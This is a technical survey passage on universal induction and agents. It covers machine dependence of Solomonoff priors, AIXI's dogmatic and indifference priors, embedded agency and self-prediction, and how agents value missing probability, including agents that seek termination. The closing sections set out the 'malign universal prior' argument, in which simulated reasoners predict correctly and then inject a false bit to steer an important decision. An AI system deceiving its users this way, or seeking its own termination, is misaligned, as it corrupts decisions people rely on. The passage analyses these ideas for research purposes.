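Müller traces the failure to a symmetry. Applying one computable relabelling to all the outputs of any set of computers with stable frequencies produces another set with stable frequencies. If the relabelling swaps the million-toss record with a string of a million zeros, for example, the new set gives the record the probability that the zeros had before. Both sets have the same pattern of imitation, so that pattern cannot distinguish them. He argues that any attempt to remove machine dependence must leave at least this ambiguity about which strings name which objects.

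His theorems cover the random walk, and the extension to every possible method is argued by analogy. One could break the symmetry with facts about the world, such as which machines are easy to build, but that would be another way of supplying prior information.

### Relying only on what holds for every machine

In the later paper *Law without law* (2018), Müller proposes a theory in which observers' states are fundamental and algorithmic probability determines what an observer will experience next. He intends these probabilities as objective chances, so they should not depend on anyone's preference for a programming language. The 2018 version fixes an arbitrary universal machine and relies on the fact that the probabilities from different universal machines agree up to a constant factor.

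McQueen and Müller (2026), who debate this theory in *Realism about the external world*, explicitly restrict its statistical claims to those that hold for every universal machine, with the machine kept fixed as the data grow. This rule allows the claim that the probability of another zero after n zeros tends to 1 as n increases, but not the claim that the probability is above 0.9 after 1,000 zeros, since the machine V is a counterexample.

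The probabilities that two universal machines assign to the same string differ by a factor that stays between fixed limits, however long the string is. This is a small difference compared with a factor that grows with the string's length, as it can for two coins. If one coin is fair and the other lands 1 with probability 0.51, their probabilities for a run of 1,000 ones differ by a factor of about 400 million, and this factor grows exponentially with the length of the run.

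The rule is sound for limits and rates of growth but harder to defend for one particular string, because some universal machine has a one-bit program that outputs that string followed by any chosen continuation. McQueen and Müller say that the theory's predictions mainly concern long strings. They compare this with perturbation theory in physics, where a parameter must be "small" but there is no exact threshold.

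Yet some of the theory's main claims concern an observer in a given state. For example, the theory implies that you should expect ordinary experiences next, however many Boltzmann brains (brains assembled by random fluctuations, complete with false memories) the universe contains. A machine tailored to your present state could reverse this prediction. The claim therefore holds only if tailored machines are excluded, but the rule as stated allows them.

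### Is M an ideal for machine learning?

Solomonoff suggested in 1997 that algorithmic probability could serve as a "gold standard" for induction systems. On this view, machine learning research approaches M as computing power grows, and researchers should aim for it. Sterkenburg doubts both claims.

He finds the idea empty as a description. For any computable prediction method, one can design a universal machine and a time limit such that only the program that runs this method counts within the limit. Every computable method, even one that works badly, therefore approximates some version of M.

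He finds it too weak as advice because it does not specify which of the infinitely many versions of M to approximate, or which approximations are better in the short term. Every computable approximation also loses the universal convergence that made M attractive. He thinks the only advice left is to include as many hypotheses as possible, and that it is more useful to study which assumptions a learning algorithm makes and where they are appropriate.

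Sterkenburg's main example is the work by Mingard and colleagues. They choose a neural network's parameters at random and record which true-or-false functions the network computes. The probability of a function falls roughly as 2 to the minus its complexity, as measured by a standard compression method. They see a qualitative similarity with Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg accepts that the finding may be important, but says that it identifies one particular bias that suits much real data. Calling this bias a stand-in for the universal prior does not explain why it suits that data.

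Ebtekar and colleagues argue that explaining generalisation, meaning success on new cases, requires universal induction. In their opening example, an unknown function maps each integer from 0 to 18 to an integer in the same range, and we observe that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and exactly one in 19 of them takes each possible value at 0. One of these functions returns x itself. Another returns the remainder when x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) is divided by 19, which is 9 when x is 0. The observations alone give no reason to prefer either function.

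Some bias must come from outside the data. Experience with earlier problems can't supply it, because predicting the next problem from earlier ones is a problem of the same kind, and the same counting argument applies. The argument also applies to evolution. If the first creatures had computed functions drawn uniformly at random, the survivors of three tests would do no better than chance on the fourth.

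They agree with Sterkenburg on this much, and like him they ask what simplicity is relative to. They replace absolute simplicity with accessibility. A string is accessible to someone who can specify it briefly using information they already have. Sending someone the text of *Hamlet* takes a long message, but three words are enough if they own a copy. They give the universal machine a second input, q, containing everything its user has access to, including programming languages and data sets. Solomonoff induction on this machine favours programs that are short given q.

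Their full regret bound limits another predictor p's advantage over q to the information about the data that p adds to q, minus what q adds to p, up to a constant. If p contains 50 relevant bits that q lacks, and q contains 30 that p lacks, p's advantage is at most about 20 bits. Irrelevant content doesn't count, so a predictor with an endless random seed in its code gains nothing from the seed unless the seed happens to match the data.

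If the user has access to a better machine, q already contains it, and a short program can find and run it. The underlying machine still matters, because it must be able to consult q with a short program. If it required 1,000 useless bits in front of every program, the unstated constant in the bound would grow by about 1,000 bits. For a machine without such obstacles, the seemingly arbitrary choice of machine mostly reflects what the user knows.

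The bound applies to an uncomputable ideal and does not guarantee good predictions. Ebtekar and colleagues note that every computable predictor can fall arbitrarily far behind another that takes about the same time to run. Sterkenburg's complaint about approximations therefore stands, because the bound can't be used to rank the ones we can build.

Whether actual networks come close to the ideal is an empirical question. Ebtekar and colleagues cite experiments by other researchers in which networks trained on the output of random programs predicted new sequences well. They concede that the training data cannot fully explain this success, since the data are compatible with any behaviour on unseen inputs. Part of the explanation must lie in the networks and the training algorithms, and Ebtekar and colleagues propose testing how much these favour short programs before any training begins.

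## Agents that plan with a universal prior

The convergence theorem limits the total extra error that a forecaster makes because of a badly chosen universal machine. But an agent's actions affect what it observes, so a badly chosen machine can keep it from ever making the observations that would correct its beliefs. The standard model of an agent with a universal prior is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI predicts the results of its actions by a form of Solomonoff induction and takes the action with the highest expected future reward.

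### How AIXI chooses

The agent and its environment take turns. At step t the agent takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ. A hypothesis about the environment is a program that reads actions and prints percepts, possibly with the help of coin tosses. It must print each percept before it reads the next action, so no percept depends on later actions. The notation

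ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

stands for the probability that hypothesis ν produces these percepts when it receives these actions. The actions after the double bar are inputs, as x is in m(y|x), and ν assigns no probability to them.

AIXI uses a mixture ξ of all hypotheses ν about its environment that a program can approximate from below, with weights such as 2^(−K(ν)). *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives an equivalent definition, in which ξ is the probability that a universal machine prints the percepts when it receives the actions and coin tosses as input.

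If the agent lives for m steps, its choice at step t is

aₜ = argmax(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(eₜ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) (rₜ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ).

The argmax picks the action that maximizes the expression after it. Each Σ sums over the possible percepts at one step, and each max picks the best action at a later step, given the percepts the agent will have received by then. For an unlimited lifetime, later rewards are multiplied by ever smaller discount weights whose sum is finite.

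Suppose that an agent has two pulls left on a machine with two levers. Lever A always pays 0.6. Lever B pays either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the two hypotheses have weight 1/2 each. (AIXI's mixture contains infinitely many hypotheses, but the calculation has the same form.)

| First pull | Reward | Probability | Best second pull | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 | A | 1.2 |
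| B | 1 | 1/2 | B | 2 |
| B | 0 | 1/2 | A | 0.6 |

Pulling B first is worth 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 0.6 = 1.3, so the agent pulls B, although A has the higher expected reward on the first pull. Pulling B shows which hypothesis is true while the agent can still use that information. With only one pull left, the information would be useless, and the agent would pull A. The formula therefore includes the value of information without a separate rule for exploration.

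### Learning only about the actions taken

Part of the convergence theorem for passive prediction still holds when an agent chooses actions. For every sequence of actions, ξ dominates the true environment μ, so the same proof limits the total error of ξ's predictions along the history that the agent and μ produce together. But as Leike and Hutter point out, this limit covers only the actions the agent takes. No theorem guarantees that the agent learns what other actions would have led to.

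Now suppose that if lever B does not pay, it breaks the machine and all later rewards are 0. With n pulls left, staying with A is worth 0.6n, while pulling B is worth 1/2 × n + 1/2 × 0 = 0.5n. Pulling A a few times first doesn't help, so the agent never pulls B. Under both hypotheses, A pays 0.6, so their weights stay at 1/2 forever. If B would in fact have paid 1 every time, the agent gets 0.4 less than it could have on every pull, even though every prediction it tests is exactly right.

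The agent would have pulled B if the favourable hypothesis had started with a weight above 0.6. In passive prediction, the data soon outweigh such a difference in the prior, but here the difference permanently determines the agent's behaviour.

Leike and Hutter cite Laurent Orseau's proof that in some computable environments AIXI does not become optimal in the long run. They also mention remedies, such as adding an exploration component or biasing the agent towards optimistic hypotheses. These remedies can do harm in environments with traps. If pulling a certain lever breaks the machine, for example, an agent that explores will eventually pull it and lose all future reward.

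### A prior that makes any policy optimal

A policy is a rule that picks an action for every history. Leike and Hutter prove that for almost any computable policy π, such as "always do nothing", there is a universal prior that makes AIXI follow π. They call this the dogmatic prior. Its construction uses a small number ε and defines a policy's value as its expected discounted reward, on a scale from 0 to 1.

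1. Define an environment ν that gives percepts the same probabilities as ξ as long as every action agrees with π. After the first action that differs, ν gives reward 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. Since π is computable, a program can approximate ν from below, so ν is one of the hypotheses.
2. Form the new mixture ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ. Every hypothesis still has positive weight, so ξ′ is universal.
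3. Along any history that follows π, ν and ξ assign equal probabilities to the percepts. Bayes' rule therefore never changes the balance between them, and ν keeps a share of 1/(1 + ε).
4. Under ν, any departure from π is worth 0. Under ξ′ it is therefore worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. If the agent expects more than ε from continuing with π, the action that π prescribes is the only optimal one.

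With ε = 0.01, the hell hypothesis has about 0.99 of the total weight, and departing from π is worth at most 0.0099. The agent departs only if it expects π to yield less than about 1% of the maximum reward. While it follows π, no evidence can weaken the hypothesis, because only a departure would test it.

As a predictor, ξ′ is almost as good as ξ. On every history that follows π, it assigns the percepts (1 + ε)/2 times the probability that ξ does, so its total log loss is less than one bit higher. The forecaster with the grue-like machine recovered as soon as its favoured prediction failed, but the agent with the dogmatic prior does not recover, because it never sees its prediction fail.

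Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI has no counterpart of the invariance theorem. For every computable policy and every margin of error, there is a universal mixture with which AIXI performs within that margin of the policy in every environment, including uncomputable ones. The choice of mixture also affects the intelligence measure that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007, which scores a policy by its value under a universal mixture ξ. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same ξ as the measure. With a dogmatic prior, it can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. A policy of doing nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if ξ is chosen suitably.

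AIXI is also Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. This result is trivial, because Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal. For any policy, the class of environments includes some that reward that policy and punish others.

One possible way to exclude such priors is to require a natural machine, and this does exclude another of Leike and Hutter's constructions, the indifference prior. This prior assumes a lifetime of m steps and two possible actions. Its machine reads m random bits before each program and uses them to decide which of the agent's actions to swap. Averaged over these bits, the percepts no longer depend on the actions, so all policies are equally good. The extra bits make every program m bits longer, and Leike and Hutter call the machine unnatural.

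The dogmatic prior is harder to dismiss because, for a simple policy such as "do nothing", the construction adds only a short routine to the original machine. The information bound from the previous section doesn't exclude it either, since a machine can be bad without containing information about the data.

An ordinary machine has a milder form of the same problem. Its mixture also contains the hell hypothesis for "do nothing", along with an opposite hypothesis in which any departure from doing nothing leads to reward 1 forever. The complexities of the two hypotheses differ by at most a constant, so their weights differ by at most a constant factor. Such a factor adds only a fixed number of bits to the loss in prediction, but here it can determine whether the agent ever acts.

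### An agent outside its own world

AIXI's hypotheses describe the environment but not the agent. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think the game is simulating the player. An agent in the physical world, however, is part of what it is trying to predict. Research on this problem is called embedded agency.

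One difficulty is that an agent can share information with its environment. Let π be the agent's policy and ν the environment, both written as programs, and suppose that ν consists of little more than a second copy of π. If π is a typical string of 1,000 bits, then K(π), K(ν) and K(π,ν) are all about 1,000. A universal prior on pairs gives (π,ν) a weight of about 2^(−1000), while a prior that treats the two as independent gives it about 2^(−2000). The universal weight is larger by a factor of 2^(I(π:ν)), by the identity from the section on conditional probability.

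AIXI's mixture corresponds to the independent prior. Wyeth and Hutter build a distribution over whole histories that separately weights each policy π by 2^(−K(π)) and each environment ν by 2^(−K(ν)). They show that, with the actions supplied, this distribution gives percepts the same probabilities as AIXI's mixture, up to a constant factor. AIXI's own actions therefore never count as evidence about the environment, even if the environment contains a copy of AIXI.

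Another difficulty is that AIXI's class of hypotheses excludes AIXI. Each hypothesis is an environment that a program can approximate from below. AIXI's policy is not even limit computable, although according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), a version that only comes close to the best expected reward is limit computable. An environment that contains another AIXI agent therefore lies outside the class, so the mixture need not dominate it and the convergence theorem does not apply.

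Adding the missing policy to the class does not solve the problem, because the larger class changes the mixture and therefore the optimal policy, which may again lie outside the class. Game theorists say that beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give the true situation positive weight. To meet this condition for agents that plan with it, a class must contain the optimal policies that result from that planning. The reflective oracles described earlier make such a class possible for agents that still treat their own actions as inputs.

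### One distribution over actions and percepts

The most direct repair is to apply M to the whole history a₁e₁a₂e₂…, treating actions like any other data. To predict a percept, the agent uses M's conditional probability given the history so far, including the action it has just taken. It then plans with these predictions as AIXI does. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI.

The weights now depend on the actions, because a hypothesis about the whole history gains weight if it gave a high probability to what the agent did. The agent can therefore learn about the world from its own actions. This makes joint AIXI a form of evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what the agent would expect after learning that it had taken that action, whereas causal decision theory considers only the action's effects.

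Wyeth and Hutter then show that the joint distribution can fail in a simple environment, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. Every second bit of the joint history copies the bit before it, the pattern on which M can fail to converge. For a certain sequence of actions, the probability that the joint distribution assigns to the whole percept sequence therefore tends to zero. AIXI's mixture keeps that probability above a positive constant because the copying environment is one of its hypotheses, so the joint distribution does not dominate AIXI's mixture.

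The damage to an actual joint AIXI agent may be small. An adversary, not the agent, chooses the bad action sequence, which is uncomputable. The best policy in this environment is to always choose 1, which produces a computable history that M learns to predict. Wyeth and Hutter say they do not know whether joint AIXI would ever produce a history on which it fails, or whether it learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

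Normalising M removes the failure for deterministic environments that a program can approximate from below. In these environments, the probability that normalised M assigns to the correct next percept tends to 1 whatever the actions are, by Lattimore and colleagues' theorem on predictable bits. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance.

In an aside, they describe a mixture that avoids the failure of dominance. It splits each hypothesis about the whole history into a part that produces actions and a part that produces percepts, and updates the weights using only the percept part. It dominates both AIXI's mixture and the joint distribution. However, its components are products of conditional probabilities, which a program cannot in general approximate from below.

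### Counting only observations as evidence

Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, uses the same way of updating for a different reason. His agent has no reward to maximise. Each of its hypotheses generates complete histories, and so predicts what both the agent and the world will do. At each step, the agent samples its next action from the mixture's prediction.

It would be a mistake for such an agent to treat its own actions as evidence. Suppose that two hypotheses make identical predictions about the world and have equal weight, but one gives action A a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. The agent takes A with probability 1/2. If it takes A and counts this as evidence, the first hypothesis's weight rises to 0.9, and the probability of A on the next step becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A random choice has made the agent more likely to repeat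 A, although it has learned nothing about the world. Under Ortega's rule, the weights stay equal until the world's responses distinguish the hypotheses.

If the agent's own actions are not evidence, it must learn how to act from actions that the world shows it. In Ortega's protocol, the history contains a series of slots, and a hidden coin toss decides whether the world or the agent fills each one. The agent can see the entries that the world fills in. For example, the history could be a list of questions, some of which come with answers. When the agent must fill a slot, its target is the entry that the world would have written there.

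Ortega proves that the agent's total divergence from these targets is finite. Let w be the prior weight of the world's true hypothesis, and let r be an upper limit on the odds that a slot falls to the agent. Then

expected sum of relative entropies over the agent's slots ≤ r · ln(1/w).

The proof starts with the entries that the world writes. The agent observes these, so by dominance the mixture's total expected divergence on them is at most ln(1/w), as in passive prediction. The coin toss doesn't depend on what the world would write, so the agent's slots are a random sample of all the slots. If a slot falls to the agent with probability ρ, its expected contribution to the agent's total is ρ/(1 − ρ) times its expected contribution to the world's.

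If the true hypothesis has a weight of 2^(−40) and the coin is fair, the expected total is at most 27.7. When each slot has one correct entry, this also limits the expected number of wrong entries. If the agent must fill nine slots in ten, r is 9 and the limit rises to about 250.

The theorem requires that the world follow a single hypothesis in the agent's class, with no missing probability. This class is smaller than M's, since a program must be able to approximate each hypothesis's conditional probabilities from below. The theorem also requires that the coin toss be hidden from the agent. If the agent can tell in advance which slots it will have to fill, a hypothesis can match every revealed answer and still prescribe different answers for the agent's slots. The same problem arises if someone chooses which answers to reveal based on their content.

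Ortega states that the result does not guarantee high reward or safety. The agent learns to write what the world would have written, so it also learns any systematic mistakes in the world's entries. He shows that the target can be any computable rule, including one that maximises a specified reward, but the agent can learn to maximise that reward only if the world demonstrates it.

### Agents that predict themselves

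Meulemans and colleagues, by contrast, treat an agent's own actions as evidence. Their agent has hypotheses about "universes", each of which assigns probabilities to actions and percepts together. It uses Bayes' rule to update its weights on these hypotheses after every action and again after every percept. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected reward, using each action as evidence when it predicts the percept that follows.

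The two approaches disagree about a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. Suppose each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. The agent has two equally probable hypotheses. In one, each player independently cooperates with probability 0.99, and in the other, each independently defects with probability 0.99. If the agent treats its own action as evidence, cooperating raises the probability that the copy cooperates from 0.5 to about 0.98, and defecting lowers it to about 0.02. If the agent treats only percepts as evidence, the probability stays at 0.5 whichever action it takes.

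| Evidence before the copy's move is known | Expected reward for cooperating | Expected reward for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| the agent's own action | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| none | 0.30 | 0.60 |

An agent that maximises reward therefore cooperates in the first case and defects in the second. Meulemans and colleagues regard the first calculation as correct for an agent that is part of its world. Defenders of causal decision theory reject that calculation because the agent's choice does not affect what its copy does.

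Ortega's objection is weaker against these agents. In his example, the habit forms because the agent samples its next action from its own predictions. An agent that picks the best response may come to predict the same habit, but it does not use that prediction to choose its action. Its past actions affect its later choices only through hypotheses that link those actions to the rest of the world.

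Whether an agent should believe in such links depends on its prior. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a Solomonoff prior over universes always produces positive mutual information between the agent's policy and its environment. As with the copy of π above, a universe whose agents share code has a shorter description than one whose agents are unrelated, so the prior gives it more weight. The result concerns beliefs before any data arrive and does not imply that the agents in our world are similar.

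Their main convergence theorem states that if the mixture dominates the true universe, its predictions of the entire future, including the agent's own actions as well as its percepts, converge to the true probabilities. The agents also need mixtures that give every possible history positive probability, because otherwise their predictions after some actions would be undefined. In the example above, the 1% chance that each player acts unexpectedly serves this purpose.

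Dominance is much harder to achieve here than in passive prediction. The true universe includes the agent's policy, and the policy depends on the mixture, so changing the prior to include the true universe also changes which universe is true. Joint AIXI has this problem because its policy lies outside the class that M covers. Meulemans and colleagues solve it both by extending reflective oracles to universes and by introducing the reflective universal inductor, a predictor that programs in its own hypothesis class can query. They prove that such a predictor exists and covers all computable universes.

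Agents of this kind can predict one another without contradiction, even though each one's behaviour depends on its predictions of the others. Meulemans and colleagues prove that when several such agents interact, their behaviour approaches a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is nearly the best response to its own beliefs. A stronger equilibrium, based on the true similarities between the agents, requires further conditions. Both allow an agent to cooperate with a copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma, which the standard Nash equilibrium rules out.

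The convergence theorem still covers only the histories that occur. An agent can predict itself and everyone else perfectly along the actual history but still hold false beliefs about an action nobody tries, so accurate self-prediction does not solve the problem of the dogmatic prior.

The constructions also leave open how an agent with limited computing power should reason. Wyeth and Hutter point out that some reflective oracles are limit computable, so a randomised procedure can approximate the corresponding agents, which makes them easier to approximate than AIXI is known to be. But these agents have unlimited computing time, and it is unclear how they would treat the possibility of improving themselves.

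### When the percepts stop

For some action sequences, a hypothesis may assign probabilities to the possible next percepts that sum to less than one. A predictor can rescale these probabilities or ignore the shortfall, but an agent has to decide how to value the missing probability. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares two interpretations of it.

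One interpretation treats a semimeasure's missing probability as the chance that the interaction ends, which some authors describe as the agent's death. AIXI's standard value function fits this interpretation because it adds up rewards only over histories that continue, and so assigns a value of 0 to everything after the end.

The missing probability can also express ignorance about what comes next. The agent's belief is then a set of probability measures, each giving every event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. After the string 11, for example, the machine V with five programs gave a 1 a probability of 9/14 and a 0 a probability of 1/14, with 4/14 missing. Under this interpretation, the probability of a 1 can be anything from 9/14 to 13/14. Normalising picks 9/10 from that range.

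Wyeth and Hutter evaluate a policy under such a belief with the Choquet integral, a kind of average for probabilities that are not additive. For these semimeasures, the result is cautious because the integral assigns any missing probability to the worst possible continuation.

They illustrate the death reading with an environment that offers two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1, while the risky action gives 2 but has a 1/2 probability of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking the safe action has value 1. If the agent always takes the risky action, the reward at step t arrives with probability 2^(−t) and has weight 2^(−t), so the value is 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3. The other rows of the table apply the other interpretations to the same environment.

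| Treatment of the missing probability | Always safe | Always risky |
|---|---|---|
| death, worth 0 from then on | 1 | 2/3 |
| ignorance, with 0 as the lowest possible reward | 1 | 2/3 |
| ignorance, with 1 as the lowest possible reward | 1 | 4/3 |
| normalised | 1 | 2 |

The first two rows agree because the worst continuation then gives no reward, as death does. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral of the discounted rewards recovers AIXI's standard value function, and in this example that holds when 0 is a possible reward. If every continuation gives a reward of at least 1, a cautious agent assumes a reward of 1 in the worst case and prefers the risky action, so the same gap in the probabilities can lead to opposite choices.

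The two readings also lead to different behavior when rewards are negative. If every reward is −1, an agent that values death at 0 will seek it. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work by Martin and colleagues on such suicidal agents. Under the ignorance reading, the worst continuation is further rewards of −1, so the agent gains nothing by ending the interaction.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match a real chance of death, and M's behaviour gives a reason to doubt that it does. As the section on convergence showed, M can assign almost all its probability to a sequence ending merely because the sequence has avoided every likely continuation. An agent that interpreted this probability as a risk of death would expect to die even if nothing harmful had happened.

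The ignorance reading also has slightly better computability properties when the agent has a general utility function instead of rewards. But it can't express some preferences, such as preferring that a process stop at a certain point over any continuation, because the Choquet integral never assigns an ending a higher value than the worst possible continuation. The death reading can express this preference because it assigns a utility to each finite history separately.

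## Whether hypotheses containing reasoning agents could steer predictions

M counts every program, however long it takes to run. Some programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings may evolve in some of those universes. In a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that such beings could take control of some of M's predictions and would have reasons to. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) restates the argument.

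1. A short program can specify a universe with simple laws in which reasoners evolve. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a few fixed rules.
2. The program also needs an output rule, which turns events in the simulated universe into bits. It might read one cell of the grid at regular intervals.
3. Reasoners who discover that their universe has simple laws can infer that their actions affect M. They can work out which output rules are short and control the events that those rules record.
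4. They simulate other universes, find people who are about to use M for an important decision, and reproduce the data those people have seen. Their program therefore keeps its weight.
5. At a moment of their choosing, they output a false continuation that leads the user to a decision they want.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a set-up in which people ask a predictor what someone in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year. They may act on the prediction long before the true answer arrives.

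The main alternative to such a program is the direct hypothesis, a program that simulates the user's own universe and reads the data from the user's sensor. This program may be long because the laws of physics don't single out that sensor, so the program has to specify where the sensor is and how to turn its physical state into bits.

### Comparing the weights

Suppose both programs give the data so far a probability of 1. Bayes' rule then multiplies both weights by the same factor, so their relative weight depends only on their lengths until one of them makes a wrong prediction. The figures below are invented and leave out constants.

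| What the program must specify, in bits | Direct hypothesis | Hypothesis with reasoners |
|---|---|---|
| the simulated universe | 300 | 200 |
| where and how to read the output | 230 | 40 |
| that the reasoners attempt the scheme | – | 10 |
| this user's sequence among their targets | – | 270 |
| total | 530 | 520 |

The reasoners need the last bits to single out the user's universe and the user's place in it. The direct hypothesis uses 530 bits for this, but the reasoners need fewer because they consider only sequences that inform important decisions made with M. Suppose these sequences have a combined weight of 2^(−260) among direct hypotheses. The user's sequence then makes up 2^(−530)/2^(−260) = 2^(−270) of the reasoners' targets.

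The 530 bits therefore cancel from the comparison. The reasoners' program outweighs the direct hypothesis if skipping unimportant sequences saves more than the 250 bits that specify the reasoners, their output rule and their scheme. Here it saves 260 bits, so their program has 2^10 times the weight, or about 1,000 to 1. If it saved 240 bits, the direct hypothesis would outweigh their program by the same factor.

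Nobody knows the figures to within ten bits. Xu guesses that a universe of reasoners in the Game of Life takes about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, with a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. He also guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a universal machine that suits the reasoners, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Together, these two factors would save only 30 to 40 bits, so the argument needs a much larger saving from skipping the places where nobody is making a decision. Xu suggests that the data behind an important decision would contain at least a megabyte, far more than a program with reasoners would need. But the length of the data doesn't measure the saving, because the direct hypothesis can also generate long data from short laws.

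Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, discusses Wei Dai's comparison of two universes with the same laws, "Predictoria", where the user lives, and "Adversaria", where the simulators live. The programs for the two universes differ only in their starting conditions and in the pointer that locates the data. Wei Dai argues that Adversaria could run a trillion simulations of Predictoria, each with about the same weight as the original, so that together they would far outweigh it.

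Running more simulations cannot increase their total weight without limit. The pointers are self-delimiting, so by Kraft's inequality their weights within one universe sum to at most one. A pointer that selects one simulation from a trillion typically needs about 40 extra bits, which cancels the gain from having a trillion simulations. More simulations can still make it more likely that some short pointer selects one of them.

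### One error within the bound

If the direct hypothesis is true, dominance limits M's total loss to 530 bits. Suppose the reasoners reproduce the data for a billion steps and then output one false bit. With only these two hypotheses, M gives the correct bit a probability of 1/1,025 and loses about 10 bits. The false bit rules out the reasoners' program, and M's later predictions are correct. The loss is less than 2% of the bound, but the user may already have acted on the false prediction, and the bound does not weight errors by their consequences.

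Commenters on Wyeth's post disagree about how reassuring the bound is. One defends a computable version of Solomonoff induction, with limits on program length and running time, because it obeys a similar bound. Another replies that programs with goals of their own can stay well within the bound and choose when to be wrong. The theorem does allow this, but the second commenter doesn't show that such programs have enough weight to matter.

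If the direct hypothesis is in the mixture, the bound limits how long the threat can last. It rules out Wei Dai's suggestion that simulators could indefinitely keep their combined weight from falling relative to the real Predictoria by ending each simulation after interfering and starting another from the unaltered history. If M gave interference a probability of 0.001 at every step and none occurred, it would lose about 0.0014 bits per step and use up its 530 bits after about 367,000 steps. That would take about four days at one step per second, but could take about a thousand years if the threat arises only at one important decision a day.

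Solomonoff induction succeeds in the long run even on what *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* calls terrible universal machines, so the threat must eventually fade. As with M's other errors, there is no general way to predict when.

Wyeth reaches a similar conclusion by counting descriptions. A hypothesis about interference must specify when it happens. Pivotal moments have short descriptions, and few short descriptions exist, so such moments eventually become rare. He expects Predictoria to learn in the end that nobody will interfere, but thinks fear of interference could influence it for many years, especially around important decisions.

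A threat may change what an agent does even if no prediction ever fails. Suppose M predicts that simulators will punish a certain action. An agent that avoids the action never tests the prediction, just as an agent with the dogmatic prior never tests whether disobedience leads to hell. A promise of reward is easier to refute, because the agent can do what the simulators want and see whether the reward arrives. In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, Kosoy recommends committing in advance not to give in to blackmail from potential simulators.

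### Do the conservation laws block the argument?

Computation adds at most a constant to shared information, so the 250 bits that specify the reasoners and their output can share at most about 250 bits with the user's data. If the data were a million bits with no pattern, no amount of simulation would produce them. It may therefore seem impossible for reasoners in one universe to learn much about a user in another.

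But if the user's laws and location determine the data, the data contain at most about 530 bits of information, however long they are. The reasoners can run all short programs, including the one for the user's universe. A short program can list all the results, including the user's data. Under the conservation laws, the scheme needs information to select an entry from this list. This takes the 270 bits in the table, which the scheme's total of 520 bits already includes.

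Random data need not change the comparison. The direct hypothesis can take random events from the coin tosses on its input tape, losing one bit for each fair toss. The reasoners' program loses no more than that if the reasoners can copy random events from their own universe to the output. If they output a fixed guess for each toss instead, their program is soon ruled out by a wrong guess.

The hypothesis must also specify when its output begins. The reasoners need time to evolve, study their universe and run their simulations first, and Wyeth credits Abram Demski with the objection that a pointer to such a late time may be too complex. Xu replies that some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. The starting time can be one of these if the reasoners anticipate it and can still act then.

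### Can the reasoners control the output?

Reasoners inside a simulated universe cannot observe which events the program outputs, so they have to guess, and most guesses will be wrong. Xu suggests that in the Game of Life they might control cells near the starting pattern, because rules that read those cells are relatively short. They could also send the same message through many channels at once. A wrong guess does not affect M's prediction for the user, so the penalty for guessing is the number of bits needed to select a case where the guess is right. The example allows 40 bits for the output rule, and its result would reverse if no controllable rule of that length could be found.

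Many simple rules start reading before any reasoner exists. Xu reports Christiano's reply that the direct hypothesis has the same problem, since it must also specify when the relevant data begin. Other rules may read a cell too often for anyone to simulate a distant universe between readings. The reasoners could finish the simulation first and transmit the results later, but their physics might not let them control a cell that quickly.

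A program that predicts correctly and then goes wrong need not be longer than one that always predicts correctly. Xu points out that the reasoners can choose this strategy themselves, so the program only has to specify a universe where someone chooses it and needs no separate instruction to go wrong. In the example, this choice adds 10 bits.

The scheme also takes resources that the reasoners could use for other goals. Xu thinks it may still be worthwhile because the amount needed is relatively fixed and there are many universes to influence. Wyeth is less sure that anyone would want to do it, and thinks caring so much about distant universes may be a philosophical mistake.

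Different groups of reasoners may want opposite decisions, so their efforts could cancel out. Xu replies that one simple universe may have most of the weight, or that few groups may care about the same decision. A hundred equally strong groups could also agree that each will act with a probability of 1%. This would lower each group's weight by about 7 bits, which in the example would cut the odds against the direct hypothesis from about 1,000 to 1 to about 10 to 1. To agree, the groups would have to predict one another without communicating. Wyeth doubts that this is easy, because the groups live in computable universes and have no access to M itself.

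### Reasoners who cannot compute M

nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the “malign universal prior” argument?*, raises a more basic difficulty. M is uncomputable, so nobody in a computable universe can use it or simulate someone who does. The reasoners must therefore be looking for people who use some computable substitute. A practical substitute would favour fast programs and give little weight to one that has to simulate a universe before it produces any useful output. The reasoners would then be able to influence M but not simulate its use, and to simulate the use of the substitute but not influence it.

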